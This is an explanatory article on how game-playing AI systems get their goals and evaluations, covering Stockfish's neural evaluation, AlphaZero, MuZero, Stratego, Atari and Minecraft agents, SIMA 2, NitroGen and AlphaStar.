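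In August 2020, the Stockfish developers added a second evaluation called NNUE, an "efficiently updatable neural network" first used in shogi. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network starts from basic inputs such as the positions of the pieces, while the old evaluation used chess concepts written by experts. Both evaluations produce a number for the same alpha-beta search.

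The NNUE network had to be small because the search runs it millions of times per second. A typical move changes the contents of only two squares, so the program updates the affected part of the calculation and reuses the rest. Even so, an engine with NNUE typically examines only about half as many positions per second as one with the old evaluation.

The better evaluation more than made up for the lost speed. In a test of 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a score of 63%. That is a lead of about 93 points on the Elo scale, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts their score against each other. A second test, with more time and processors, gave a lead of 89 points.

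The developers trained the network to predict the scores that an engine gave to millions of positions after a search of moderate depth. That engine used the old evaluation, so the first networks probably inherited some of its assumptions. But the scores also reflected several moves of look-ahead, so the network could learn to recognise without searching that an attack would succeed, whereas an engine using the old formula had to search to discover this.

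For a while, Stockfish used both a neural network and a hand-written formula to evaluate positions. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, a chess-programming wiki article, the network handled positions in which material was fairly even, and the faster formula handled the rest. When the first official version with a network came out, Doggers reported an estimated gain of 130 Elo points in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*.

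Stockfish's developers removed its hand-written evaluation in July 2023. *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023) explains that they thought it was probably the best of its kind, but that it made up roughly a quarter of the engine's code and had become unimportant for its strength. In a test of 100,000 games, removing it lowered the engine's rating by 2.35 Elo points. By contrast, *Syzygy tablebases*, a Stockfish documentation page, puts the old evaluation about 250 points behind the network, a gap at which the weaker engine would score about 19%.

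The change made Stockfish's evaluations harder to interpret for people who study chess. The old evaluation could print separate scores for features such as passed pawns and space, so a player could see why Stockfish preferred a position. The network gives a more accurate score but no such breakdown. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023), one user argued that comparing the two evaluations helped players discover patterns and that grandmasters he knew found this useful.

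Training data has changed too. The developers of Stockfish 18 used more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's method, and they used hundreds of billions for version 19. Leela learned to evaluate positions from self-play, so much of Stockfish's evaluation now comes from the results of games and little from maxims. But people still choose the network's inputs. Version 18 added inputs for threatened pieces, and version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. Shannon's formula also had terms for pawn structure, but he had to choose their weights himself.

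| Version | Change to the evaluation | Developers' estimate of the gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (2020) | Network added beside the hand-written formula | About 130 Elo points |
| 16.1 (2024) | Formula removed; second, smaller network added for easily decided positions | Up to 27 |
| 18 (January 2026) | Inputs for threatened pieces | Up to 46 |
| 19 (September 2026) | Inputs for pairs of pawns; smaller network removed | Up to 44 |

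Stockfish 19 is the current version. Its developers report that it wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses against version 18. A game pair is two games from the same opening, with each engine playing White once. They say version 18 is already stronger than any human, even when it runs on old or low-end hardware. On the most powerful hardware, it searches more than 500 million positions per second, about four times Deep Blue's average.

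The measured gain between versions depends heavily on the test. In the February 2026 rating list of SCCT (2026), a hobbyist's competition, version 18 has 3,803 points and version 17 has 3,800, each with a margin of error of five. About 73% of the games ended in draws. When both engines defend that well, the stronger one needs an unbalanced opening to have much chance of winning, so the choice of openings can make the same improvement look large or negligible.

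### AlphaZero's search

AlphaZero replaced the hand-written evaluation three years before Stockfish did, and it also replaced alpha-beta search. Its network evaluates a position by predicting the final result on a scale from −1 to +1, so a narrow win and a crushing one both count as +1.

The search grows a tree one simulation at a time. Starting from the current position, AlphaZero repeatedly follows the move a with the highest

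Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N ÷ (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a. P(a) is the probability the network assigns to that move, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n(a) is the number that tried the move, and c controls how much the program explores. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search adds the result to the average of each move on the path there. On Black's turns, the search uses the values from Black's point of view.

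The first part of the formula favours moves that have done well. The second favours moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move. In the position from the first section, White's knight can capture a rook, but the capture allows checkmate. Suppose the network gives the capture a probability of 0.6 and a quiet defensive move 0.1, and that c is 1.25.

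After 16 simulations, the search has tried the capture 14 times with an average value of +0.5, and the quiet move once with a value of +0.2. The capture scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 4 ÷ 15 = 0.70. The quiet move scores 0.2 + 1.25 × 0.1 × 4 ÷ 2 = 0.45, so the next simulation tries the capture again.

By the hundredth simulation, the search has found Black's queen move. After 90 tries, the capture's average has fallen to −0.1 and its score to about −0.02. If the quiet move still averages +0.2 after nine tries, it scores about 0.33. The search will now spend most of its remaining simulations on the quiet move. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often.

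AlphaZero could play well while examining far fewer positions than Stockfish. In their first match, it searched about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero's network was much slower to calculate than Stockfish's evaluation function, but directed the search to a small number of promising moves.

AlphaZero used self-play in place of hand-written evaluation terms, their weights and the human rules for choosing which moves to examine, and it had no opening book. The programmers still wrote the rules of chess and its win condition. Silver and colleagues also list smaller pieces of built-in knowledge. For example, they scaled the random exploration noise to the typical number of legal moves, and they scored training games that went on too long as draws. Scoring those games as draws slightly changed the goal, because a player who would eventually have won received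 no reward.

Training for chess took about nine hours and 44 million games. It was this quick because the researchers used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, to generate games.

### The match against Stockfish

In 2017, Silver and colleagues reported a 100-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish 8, which still used its hand-written evaluation. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Each side had one minute per move. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs, while Stockfish ran 64 search threads with one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined.

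Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original programmers, objected to these conditions. The memory was far too small for so many threads, and the developers had hardly tested the engine with that many. The version was a year old, and the fixed minute per move kept Stockfish from saving time on easy moves to use on difficult ones. Other critics pointed out that Stockfish had no opening book and that there was no agreed way to compare TPUs with ordinary processors.

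The researchers answered most of these objections with a longer match and published the results in *Science* in 2018. Stockfish had 44 processor cores, 32 gigabytes of memory and a database of solved endgames. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost six and drew the other 839. It also beat a newer development version of Stockfish and a version of Stockfish with an opening book.

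The second match supports the claim that AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, but by less than the first match suggested. AlphaZero's score fell from 64% to about 57%, which reduces its estimated lead from 100 Elo points to about 52. The two programs' hardware was still hard to compare. Stockfish later gained more than 52 points from its first neural network alone, and its developers estimated that Stockfish 14 was at least 400 points stronger than Stockfish 7, a top engine in 2016. AlphaZero has never played these later versions in public, so its results only show how it compared with engines of its time.

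Once Stockfish had a learned evaluation, alpha-beta search was again good enough to win the leading engine championships. AlphaZero's learned evaluation therefore appears to have mattered more for chess than its replacement for alpha-beta search.

### Known rules and hidden pieces

All these engines receive the full position, whereas a Stratego program has the complete rules but cannot see which enemy piece is which. DeepMind's DeepNash, a Stratego program from 2022, did not search during play because the number of possible enemy set-ups was so large. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program that does search, but first estimates what the enemy's hidden pieces are.

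Ataraxos learns from the wins, draws and losses in games against itself. One network arranges its 40 pieces and another moves them. When players hide information, self-play can cycle through strategies without improving, like a rock-paper-scissors player switching from rock to paper to scissors. The researchers counter this with a penalty that keeps the program's choices fairly random and limits on how much its policy can change at each update. They allow large changes under a strong penalty early in training, then reduce both. When they relaxed the penalty too quickly, the program improved rapidly at first but became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

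A third network, the *belief network*, learns to identify hidden pieces. During training, the researchers can give it the correct answers because they have the full record of every self-play game. In a match, it receives only what a player would know, such as which pieces have moved and therefore cannot be bombs or the flag. It predicts the pieces one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account so that together they form a plausible army.

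Before each move, Ataraxos goes through these steps:

1. The belief network produces a collection of complete positions that fit what the program has seen, with likelier positions appearing more often.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays the game forward from these positions, using its move network for both sides.
3. It stops after a set number of moves, evaluates the positions it has reached and averages the results for each candidate.
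4. It raises the probability of the moves that did well, within limits like those used in training, and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities.

In the match described below, the search used 1,000 of these continuations, each 40 half-moves long, and took 1.26 seconds per move on average.

This avoids the error in the earlier flag-and-bomb example, where the search wrongly predicted a certain win. In Ataraxos's continuations, the move network chooses moves without access to the hidden pieces' identities, so it would attack the bomb about half the time and the average would reflect the real risk.

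Because Ataraxos chooses at random in the last step, it plays a mixed strategy, which games with hidden information can require. Even for chess, Shannon suggested choosing at random between nearly equal moves, so that an opponent could not keep winning by repeating the same game.

Sokota and colleagues tested Ataraxos in 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. The games took place over three weeks, which gave Niemeijer time to look for weaknesses, and he knew the program would not adapt to him. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

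If the games against Niemeijer had been independent, an equally strong player would have had less than a 0.03% chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive ones. The researchers acknowledge that the games were not independent, since Niemeijer changed his tactics during the series. This probably makes the result more impressive, because only the human could learn between games.

A less obvious limitation of the belief network is that it learns how copies of Ataraxos arrange and move their pieces, and a person may do both differently. The researchers randomly disabled parts of the network during training to help it handle unfamiliar play. Twenty games against one champion are good evidence that this works against strong human strategies, but they can't rule out a rare strategy that misleads the network. Unusual opponents have beaten otherwise superhuman Go programs.

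Ataraxos played 163 million games in its main training run, which took one week on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. Its belief network needed four more of these processors for four days. Training cost a few thousand dollars in total. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), which quotes a report by Ars Technica, says that DeepNash trained for two to three months on 1,024 of Google's chips. The Ataraxos team estimates that this would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices. DeepNash also played about 34 times as many games and did not reach the level of the best humans.

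Much of the saving came from a simulator that the researchers wrote for graphics processors and designed to handle roughly ten million board updates per second. It implements every rule of competitive Stratego, including the complicated limits on chasing an enemy piece back and forth. Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to work for other decisions with hidden information if someone can build a fast, accurate simulator. Without one, a program that searches has to learn a model of its environment, as MuZero does.

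## Agents that play many games

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with one method, but its programmers wrote out the rules of each game and trained a separate network for it. Researchers describe many other systems as "general" or "multi-game", and they use these terms in at least three ways. The terms can mean that one program reads the formal rules of any game and starts playing, that one learning method works for many games but needs a separate training run for each, or that one network plays all the games with the same weights.

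| What stays the same | What each new game needs | Where the goal comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solver | A formal description of the rules | The description, which assigns a result to every final position | General Game Playing |
| The learning method | A new network, trained on that game | The game's score or result, used as a reward | DQN, Agent57, MuZero, DreamerV3 |
| The network's weights | Ideally nothing, often some extra training | A demonstration, an instruction, or the habits of recorded players | Gato, SIMA 2, NitroGen |

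Luo and colleagues treat a method that can learn many games and a single network that can play many games as separate achievements. For example, MuZero's method works for both Go and Pong, but a network trained on Pong cannot play Go.

### Solvers that read the rules

General Game Playing is a research field built around a competition that researchers at Stanford University started in 2005. The organisers send each program the rules of a game in a logical notation called the Game Description Language. The program has some time to analyse the rules and then a fixed time for each move. Its programmers don't know the game in advance, so they can't write an evaluation function for that game.

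The game description lists the players and the starting position, and defines which moves are legal, what each move changes and when the game ends. It also gives each player a score from 0 to 100 for every final position. In tic-tac-toe, a player could get 100 for a line of three, 50 for a full board without a line, and 0 if the opponent has a line. The program therefore receives the win condition in a form it can calculate with. Swapping the 100 and the 0 would make the same program try to avoid making a line, without any retraining or rewriting.

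The description does not specify that the centre square is useful. Some early entrants automatically derived an evaluation function from the rules. CadiaPlayer, a program from Reykjavik University that won the competition in 2007 and 2008, instead used Monte Carlo tree search. It played semi-random games to the end and averaged the results for each candidate move. If a win is worth 100 points, a draw 50 and a loss 0, a move that leads to 60 wins, 10 draws and 30 losses in 100 games scores 65.

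The main limitation of general game playing is that someone has to write out each game's rules in full. The original notation, the Game Description Language, could not express dice or hidden cards, although a later extension can. GVGAI, a related competition for simple video games, gave programs a simulator, so they could try an action in a copy of the game before committing to it. Few commercial video games come with either a formal description of their rules or a simulator of this kind.

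### Learning from the game's score

DeepMind's Deep Q-Network, or DQN, learned from the screen and the score. Moufarek and Bolton (2026) report in *From Atari to EVE Online* that it learned 49 Atari games without any game-specific engineering. Each game had its own network and training run.

The network receives the last four screens and outputs a number, Q, for each joystick action. Q is a forecast of the total future reward, with later rewards discounted. DQN usually takes the action with the highest Q and occasionally a random one. After each action, the training procedure moves its Q towards

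r + γ × (the highest Q on the next screen),

where r is the reward just received and γ is 0.99. If the action earned a reward of 1 and the highest Q on the next screen is 5, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. Over many updates, the forecasts spread backward from the moment of scoring to the actions that made it possible.

The reward was the change in the game's score, clipped to between −1 and 1, so gains of 10 and 1,600 points both counted as 1. The researchers clipped rewards because they wanted to use the same settings for every game. A goal in Pong is worth one point, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600, and a learning rate that suits one game may be far too high for the other.

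This can change which behaviour is best. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats pellets while avoiding ghosts, but after eating a special pellet she can briefly eat the ghosts too. Suppose that she has time to eat either ten ordinary pellets or all four ghosts. Ignoring the discount, the two choices compare as follows:

| Behaviour | Points in the game | Total after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Eat ten pellets, worth 10 points each | 100 | 10 |
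| Eat four ghosts, worth 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points | 3,000 | 4 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, chasing the ghosts brings in 30 times as many points as eating the pellets, but eating the pellets earns two and a half times as much clipped reward. DeepMind reported in 2018 that agents trained with clipping ate pellets and ignored the ghosts, whereas agents trained with a method that rescaled the rewards for each game learned to chase the ghosts. DQN was trained to maximise clipped reward, which is not quite the same as the score.

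Researchers compare Atari results across games with a *human-normalised score*,

100 × (agent − random play) ÷ (human − random play),

where each term is an average game score. Zero means no better than pressing buttons at random, and 100 means as good as the human reference, a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. DQN reached at least 75 in 29 of its 49 games. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored 0, because the player has to make a long series of correct jumps and climbs before earning the first point. A learner that never earns a point has nothing to spread backward.

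Agent57, a DeepMind system from 2020, was the first to beat the human reference in all 57 games of the usual Atari set. It gives itself a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, so the reward becomes

game reward + β × novelty.

Agent57 trains a family of 32 policies with different discounts and different values of β, the weight on the exploration bonus. A policy with β = 0 is trained only on the game's score, while a policy with a high β mostly explores. A separate controller selects the policy for each episode based on the scores each has recently achieved. The bonus gets the system through the stretches of Montezuma's Revenge without rewards, and the controller stops it from continuing to explore when that lowers the score. Discounts that give later rewards more weight help in games such as Skiing, where the penalty for missed gates arrives only at the end of the run.

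### How MuZero searches without the rules

DQN and Agent57 choose actions directly from their networks' forecasts. MuZero also searches, using three networks in place of written rules:

1. The *representation network* turns recent observations into a *hidden state*, a set of numbers with no prescribed meaning. In Atari, it uses the last 32 screens and the actions taken between them.
2. The *dynamics network* takes a hidden state and a possible action. It outputs the next hidden state and the reward it expects from that action.
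3. The *prediction network* takes a hidden state and outputs a probability for each action and a value.

Before each move, MuZero runs the representation network once on the real observations. The prediction network gives the initial move probabilities, and the program removes illegal moves. MuZero then builds a search tree using almost the same selection formula as AlphaZero. Atari scores have no fixed upper limit, so MuZero rescales the values in the tree to between 0 and 1 before using the formula.

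At the edge of the tree, where AlphaZero would apply the written rules, MuZero runs the dynamics network to get the next hidden state and the prediction network to evaluate it. It then passes the result back up the path, including any imagined rewards. Suppose that a path brings a reward of 0 and then a reward of 1, and ends in a hidden state with a value of 4. With a discount of 0.997, the path is worth

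0 + 0.997 × 1 + 0.997² × 4 ≈ 4.97.

Beyond the first move of its search, MuZero can consider illegal moves or continue past checkmate. Illegal moves never occur in its real games, so the prediction network learns to give them probabilities close to zero. Training also teaches the model to keep predicting the same value after a game ends.

To train the networks, the procedure picks a moment from a recorded game and has the model imagine the next five actions that MuZero actually took. It compares the outputs with what happened:

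| Output | What it should match |
|---|---|
| Action probabilities | How often the search tried each action at that moment |
| Value | The final result in a board game; in Atari, the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of what came later |
| Reward | The reward that the game actually gave |

The hidden state has no target of its own. The procedure adjusts all three networks together to make these outputs more accurate.

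MuZero equalled AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, although it had no access to the rules during its search. On the 57 Atari games, its median human-normalised score was about 2,041, compared with 1,921 for the best earlier system. It used 20 billion frames per game, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. Despite its high median, MuZero scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, since a learned model doesn't help a system find a reward it has never experienced.

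Search helped MuZero much more in Go than in Atari. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that its Go play kept improving as they increased its search time from a tenth of a second to ten seconds. In Atari, the gains levelled off at about 100 simulations, and even a single simulation gave good results, probably because the policy had already learned most of what search could add.

### DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4

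*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, which learns a model that predicts the next observation, the reward and whether the game continues. DreamerV3 uses this model to generate 15-step sequences from moments in recorded play, and trains its policy on them. When it plays the real game, the policy chooses actions directly, without search.

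Its designers also wanted to stop adjusting the settings for every game. According to Luo and colleagues, one configuration served for more than 150 tasks, with a separate model and policy for each. DreamerV3 copes with rewards of very different sizes by having its networks predict them on a compressed scale,

sign(x) × ln(1 + |x|).

A pellet's 10 points become about 2.4, and a ghost's 1,600 points become about 7.4. The program converts the predictions back before adding them up, so the ghosts from the earlier example are still worth 3,000 points and the pellets 100. This method makes learning easier and, unlike clipping, doesn't change which behaviour is best.

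DreamerV3 was also the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. Minecraft has no score, so the researchers had to supply a goal. They gave a reward of 1 the first time the player obtained each of 12 items in an episode, including logs, a wooden pickaxe and finally a diamond, along with small rewards for health. This reward shaping used human knowledge of the steps that lead to a diamond. The researchers also made blocks break faster, because a policy that chooses actions partly at random rarely holds a button down long enough to break them at normal speed.

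Dreamer 4 learned to get diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. The researchers trained its model of the game on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). The policy first imitated the recorded players and then improved by trial and error inside the model. The rewards came from events in the recordings, such as a player obtaining an item. When the researchers ran the policy in the real game, it got an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long attempts and a diamond in 0.7%. The diamond rate is low, but getting a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

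### One network, many games

Gato, a DeepMind network from 2022, used one set of weights for 604 tasks, including Atari games, image captioning and stacking blocks with a robot arm. The researchers converted screens, words and joystick actions into one kind of sequence and trained Gato to predict the next action in recordings of successful agents. The training formula contained no game score, but scores influenced Gato indirectly because the recorded agents had mostly learned from them and the researchers discarded the agents' weaker attempts.

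Gato had to infer which task it was doing. Researchers could specify the goal by beginning the input sequence with part of a successful attempt, though in Atari games the screen usually reveals the task. Gato scored at least half as well as the expert agents in more than 450 of its tasks, and it reached the human average in 23 Atari games. Training by imitation does little to push a system beyond the performance in its recordings, a limit that DQN and MuZero avoid by learning without demonstrations.

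Designers can also give such a network a goal by asking for a score. The network is trained on recorded actions, each paired with the total reward that followed it. During play, the designers request a high total, and the network chooses actions that tended to precede one. Luo and colleagues describe a network of this kind trained on 41 Atari games. They note that the request can only select behaviour present in the data, so asking for a million points achieves nothing if no recorded player came close.

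### SIMA 2 takes instructions

DeepMind then turned to games in which a person states the goal in words. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced SIMA, an agent for three-dimensional games, and said the work "isn't about achieving high game scores". The first version could follow short instructions such as "Go to the campfire". Moufarek and Bolton explain the change by pointing out that the real world has no scores or rule books.

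The SIMA Team's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes the second version of SIMA, a small Gemini language model that receives video from the screen and outputs keyboard and mouse actions. It gets no hidden information from the game. It can reason in text before acting, so users can give it indirect instructions. When a user asked it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it worked out that this meant the red one. It can also follow instructions given as a sketch on the screen or as emojis, such as an axe next to a tree.

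SIMA 2 receives an instruction during play, but the team used other signals to train it. The model first learned to reproduce human players' key presses and mouse movements from recordings paired with written instructions. A larger Gemini model added reasoning and dialogue to some of these examples. SIMA 2 then practised tasks that each had a saved game, an instruction and a program that checks for success. For "Gather wood", the program might look for an on-screen message that wood has entered the inventory. The reward then depends on that message, so the team has to make sure the message shows that the agent has followed the instruction.

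The team measured success with similar checks and with human judges. To reduce accidental successes, some tests required the message to stay on the screen for several seconds, and in others an agent failed if it kept acting after it had finished. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports overall success rates of 65% for SIMA 2, 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for people. These rates are for games SIMA 2 had trained on, but from starting points it had not seen. It did worse in unfamiliar games.

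The comparison between SIMA 2 and human players depends partly on the time limits, some of which were as short as three seconds. The human players knew the games but were sometimes slow to start or struggled with the controls. They did better without the limits. SIMA 2 came close to the human players at interacting with and managing objects. It was further behind in gathering resources and in combat, such as hunting a deer in the Viking game Valheim, where the player has to approach from downwind and react quickly if the animal runs.

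Game training also reduced the model's general ability. Compared with the original Gemini model, its scores fell by 8% on a coding test, 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a test of scientific knowledge. The *SIMA 2* paper calls this a minor regression, but the 20% drop seems more than minor.

SIMA 2 can also practise without human players or hand-written checks. The team demonstrated this in ASKA, a village-building game that it had kept out of the earlier training:

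1. A Gemini model looks at the current situation and sets a task that seems achievable, such as gathering berries.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. A second Gemini model watches the video and gives the attempt a score from 0 to 100. It considers whether SIMA 2 completed the task and whether it wasted actions, and 50 or more counts as success.
4. The team trains SIMA 2 on the scored attempts, and the cycle begins again.

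The designers now exert their influence through the instructions for the task-setting and scoring models. They adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos. The task-setting model can also use information about which skills are weak to set more tasks that use them.

SIMA 2 at first scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed list of ASKA tasks. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average exceeded that of experienced human players. But the same kind of Gemini model supplied the training scores and measured the improvement, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned to do what that model scores highly. In a less circular test, a person instructed the agent through the game's early stages. The practised version got much further than the original and built a shelter within an hour.

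SIMA 2 has difficulty with long tasks, and its memory is short because a long record of past screens would slow it down. In some demonstrations, the team had a larger Gemini model watch the game and break a goal down into instructions for SIMA 2. DeepMind's next game project involves longer tasks. Moufarek and Bolton plan to start with an offline copy of EVE Online, a space game in which players' plans can run for months or years.

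### NitroGen has no stated goal

NitroGen, a game-playing network from Nvidia and several universities, learned from far more games than SIMA 2 but takes no instructions. Its training set contains 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, *NitroGen*, 2026).

Most gameplay videos don't show which buttons the player pressed. The researchers found 71,000 hours of videos in which a small picture of the gamepad lights up as the player uses it. They trained a second network to read these pictures, and it identified the buttons correctly in 96% of frames. They discarded stretches with little activity, because a model trained on all the footage predicted inaction too often. They also covered the picture of the gamepad before training NitroGen, which could otherwise have copied the buttons from it.

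NitroGen receives a single screen and outputs the next 16 gamepad actions. It is trained only to match what recorded players did. If a screen shows both a treasure chest and an enemy, NitroGen will tend to do what most players did on similar screens, and users cannot instruct it to do otherwise. The researchers therefore chose test tasks in which the opening screen makes the right behaviour fairly obvious. Only the human judges knew the goals of these tasks, such as defeating a boss.

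To measure transfer, the researchers left one game out of the training set, trained NitroGen on the rest and then gave it a limited amount of training on the missing game. They compared it with an identical network that had only the training on that game. They repeated this for two games. The improvement in the success rate averaged 10% in a game of the *roguelike* type, which has randomly generated levels seen from above, and 25% in a three-dimensional action role-playing game. With 30 hours of training data from the role-playing game, the gain depended on the task:

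| Type of task | Relative improvement in success rate |
|---|---|
| Combat | 52% |
| Navigation | 25% |
| Mechanics specific to the game | 5% |

The widely quoted gain of "up to 52%" is therefore the best result for one kind of task in one game. The gain is also relative, so a network that succeeded in 25% of attempts would reach 38%, not 77%. The pattern makes sense because many action games reward dodging and striking at the right moment, but few share a particular puzzle or crafting system. Role-playing games of this type also made up more than a third of the training videos.

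### What carries over from game to game

Zhang and colleagues studied transfer more systematically in a 2026 study that Luo and colleagues summarise. They trained models in 120 configurations that differed in the amount of gameplay data, the variety of game worlds and model size. More data improved performance in the games the models had trained on. More variety helped in related games but did little for distant ones.

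The study also found that training had two phases. The models first improved across a broad range of games, apparently because they were learning to use the interface, such as how mouse movements turn the camera. They then learned about particular worlds, and these gains did not transfer to unrelated games. A network that plays many games may therefore have learned one set of controls very well and separate knowledge for each group of similar games. This fits NitroGen's results, where combat skills transferred but skills with special mechanics hardly did.

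Variety also helped in a test where models had to predict the next screen of a game. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) compared a model trained on 20 games, with two recordings of each, and one trained on a similar amount of data from only four games. After a little extra training on five new games, the 20-game model predicted 34.0% of screens exactly and the four-game model 29.2%. Before the extra training, no model in the study got more than 3% right, so training on more games helped the models adapt faster, but they still needed the extra training to be useful. The study used only one training run per model, which makes the five-point difference less certain.

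Extra training data can also hurt performance. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) reports on seven small models, each trained on a different combination of combat, obstacle-course and dodging games. A model trained without combat games scored 0 in a shooting game. Models trained on obstacle courses did worse in a survival game, where they kept running forward and fell off. This habit probably caused the drop, rather than the smaller share of dodging games in their training data, because combat games reduced that share just as much without causing a similar drop. Each model played only ten rounds per game.

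*Gym-V* (2026) found something similar after training models by trial and error on one game and testing them on four. Most of the improvement stayed in the original game, and training on FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, made a model worse at the number puzzle 2048. In simpler tasks that needed only one response, the researchers traced the worst cases to a default strategy that worked in training but was wrong elsewhere.

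### How much the interface supplies

A model with plenty of relevant knowledge still needs a way to act on it. The SIMA Team tested Gemini models without game training on the keyboard-and-mouse tasks from its ten training environments. The smaller model succeeded in 3.2% of attempts and the larger one in 7.0%, although the team had worked hard on their prompts. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, the games researcher Julian Togelius calls playing in real time from the picture alone "hard mode".

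Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, tested a general language model in Minecraft through an easier interface. They put four agents in a newly generated world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, without giving them a strategy or assigning roles. One of the agents killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

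The agents controlled a Minecraft character by writing short programs for Mineflayer, a public software library that returns information about the game as text. They did not see the screen or press keys. One program could make the character walk to certain coordinates and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. To do the same, SIMA 2 would have to find the ore in the picture, steer around obstacles, aim at each block and hold down the mouse button. Mineflayer and its route-finding add-on handle these tasks for the agents. They also give the agents information that no human player has, such as the exact position of blocks behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state.

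To find the dragon's portal, for example, players throw an Eye of Ender, an item that flies towards the nearest portal. Human players estimate the direction by watching it. One agent threw two eyes from different places and recorded their coordinates every 50 milliseconds. From the first throw, it calculated a line that started at (17.5, −164.5) on the map and ran 0.324 blocks east and 0.946 blocks north for every block travelled. The line from the second throw crossed it at (432, −1376), about 1,280 blocks from the first line's starting point. The portal room was at (463, −1406), 43 blocks from where the lines crossed.

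The agent had to devise this method and program it correctly, but could do so only because the interface supplied precise coordinates. An error of one degree in the first line would have shifted that line sideways by about 22 blocks at that distance, and a person judging by eye could easily be off by several degrees.

Mineflayer did not supply a plan, so the agents had to gather materials in the right order and divide the work themselves. They also had to recover from mistakes. When one agent drowned carrying all twelve eyes they needed, another collected them two and a half minutes before they would have vanished. The agents took about 21 hours to recognise that crystals on top of tall pillars kept healing the dragon, even though Gemini 4 Argon had learned a great deal about Minecraft from its training data. The experiment is good evidence that such agents can pursue one goal for more than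 a day, but not that they can play an unknown game or control a character from images of the game. Faldor and colleagues make the same assessment, and add that this was a single run on Easy difficulty, so its success rate is unknown.

Other developers have claimed similar results, but their agents had more help. Faldor and colleagues mention a Claude Opus 5 agent that defeated the dragon on Normal difficulty with 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, and another system that defeated it in a fixed world with the monsters turned off. The three results are hard to rank because the difficulty, the tools and the worlds all differ.

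Luo and colleagues isolated the effect of the interface in NetHack, a dungeon game, by giving the same kind of agent either basic actions or a library of ready-made skills. They report that the skills nearly tripled the agents' progress without extra training and cut the computation used per game by 86%. Agents given both kept much of this advantage and could still handle situations that no skill covered.

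## Agents for real-time strategy games

StarCraft II keeps running while a program computes its next action. Neither DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, nor OpenAI Five, which plays the team game Dota 2, searches during play. Each uses a network that takes the latest observation and outputs an action within a fraction of a second, after slow, computationally intensive training.

The two systems also received their goals in different ways. AlphaStar learned first from human games and then mainly from wins and losses. OpenAI Five used no human games, but its designers wrote a formula that assigned a value to events such as a hero's death.

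### What AlphaStar sees and does

A StarCraft II player starts with a small base and a few workers, then gathers resources and builds an army. A player with no buildings left loses.

AlphaStar receives data from the game instead of the picture on the screen. According to Vinyals and colleagues, each observation lists up to 512 units and buildings, with properties such as type, owner, health and position. It also includes AlphaStar's resources and upgrades, and a coarse map of the terrain.

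Human players can look closely at only one part of the map at a time, so the designers gave AlphaStar a camera with the same limitation. When AlphaStar's units can see an enemy outside the camera's view, the network receives little more than the enemy's owner and position. AlphaStar must use an action to move the camera before it can get more detail or place a building there.

The network builds each action from a series of choices:

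1. What to do, such as attack or build a worker, from several hundred options.
2. How long to wait before the next observation.
3. Whether to act at once or after finishing earlier orders.
4. Which units should do it.
5. Which unit or location to target, with locations on a grid of 256 × 256 points.

Each choice depends on the ones before it, so the probability of a complete action is a product:

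P(action) = P(type) × P(delay, given the type) × P(units, given both) × …

AlphaStar chooses the parts of each action in sequence, which makes a game with about 10²⁶ possible actions per step manageable. Suppose there are 300 types of action and AlphaStar has 50 units. The types and the 65,536 target points alone make about 20 million combinations, and each could apply to any of 2⁵⁰ groups of units. Instead of scoring every combination, the network can score the 300 types, add units to the group one at a time, and then score the target points.

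AlphaStar controls how often it observes the game. On average, it sets a delay of 370 milliseconds before its next observation, and processing adds about 110 more. If an attack starts just after an observation, AlphaStar typically takes about half a second to respond, and sometimes several seconds.

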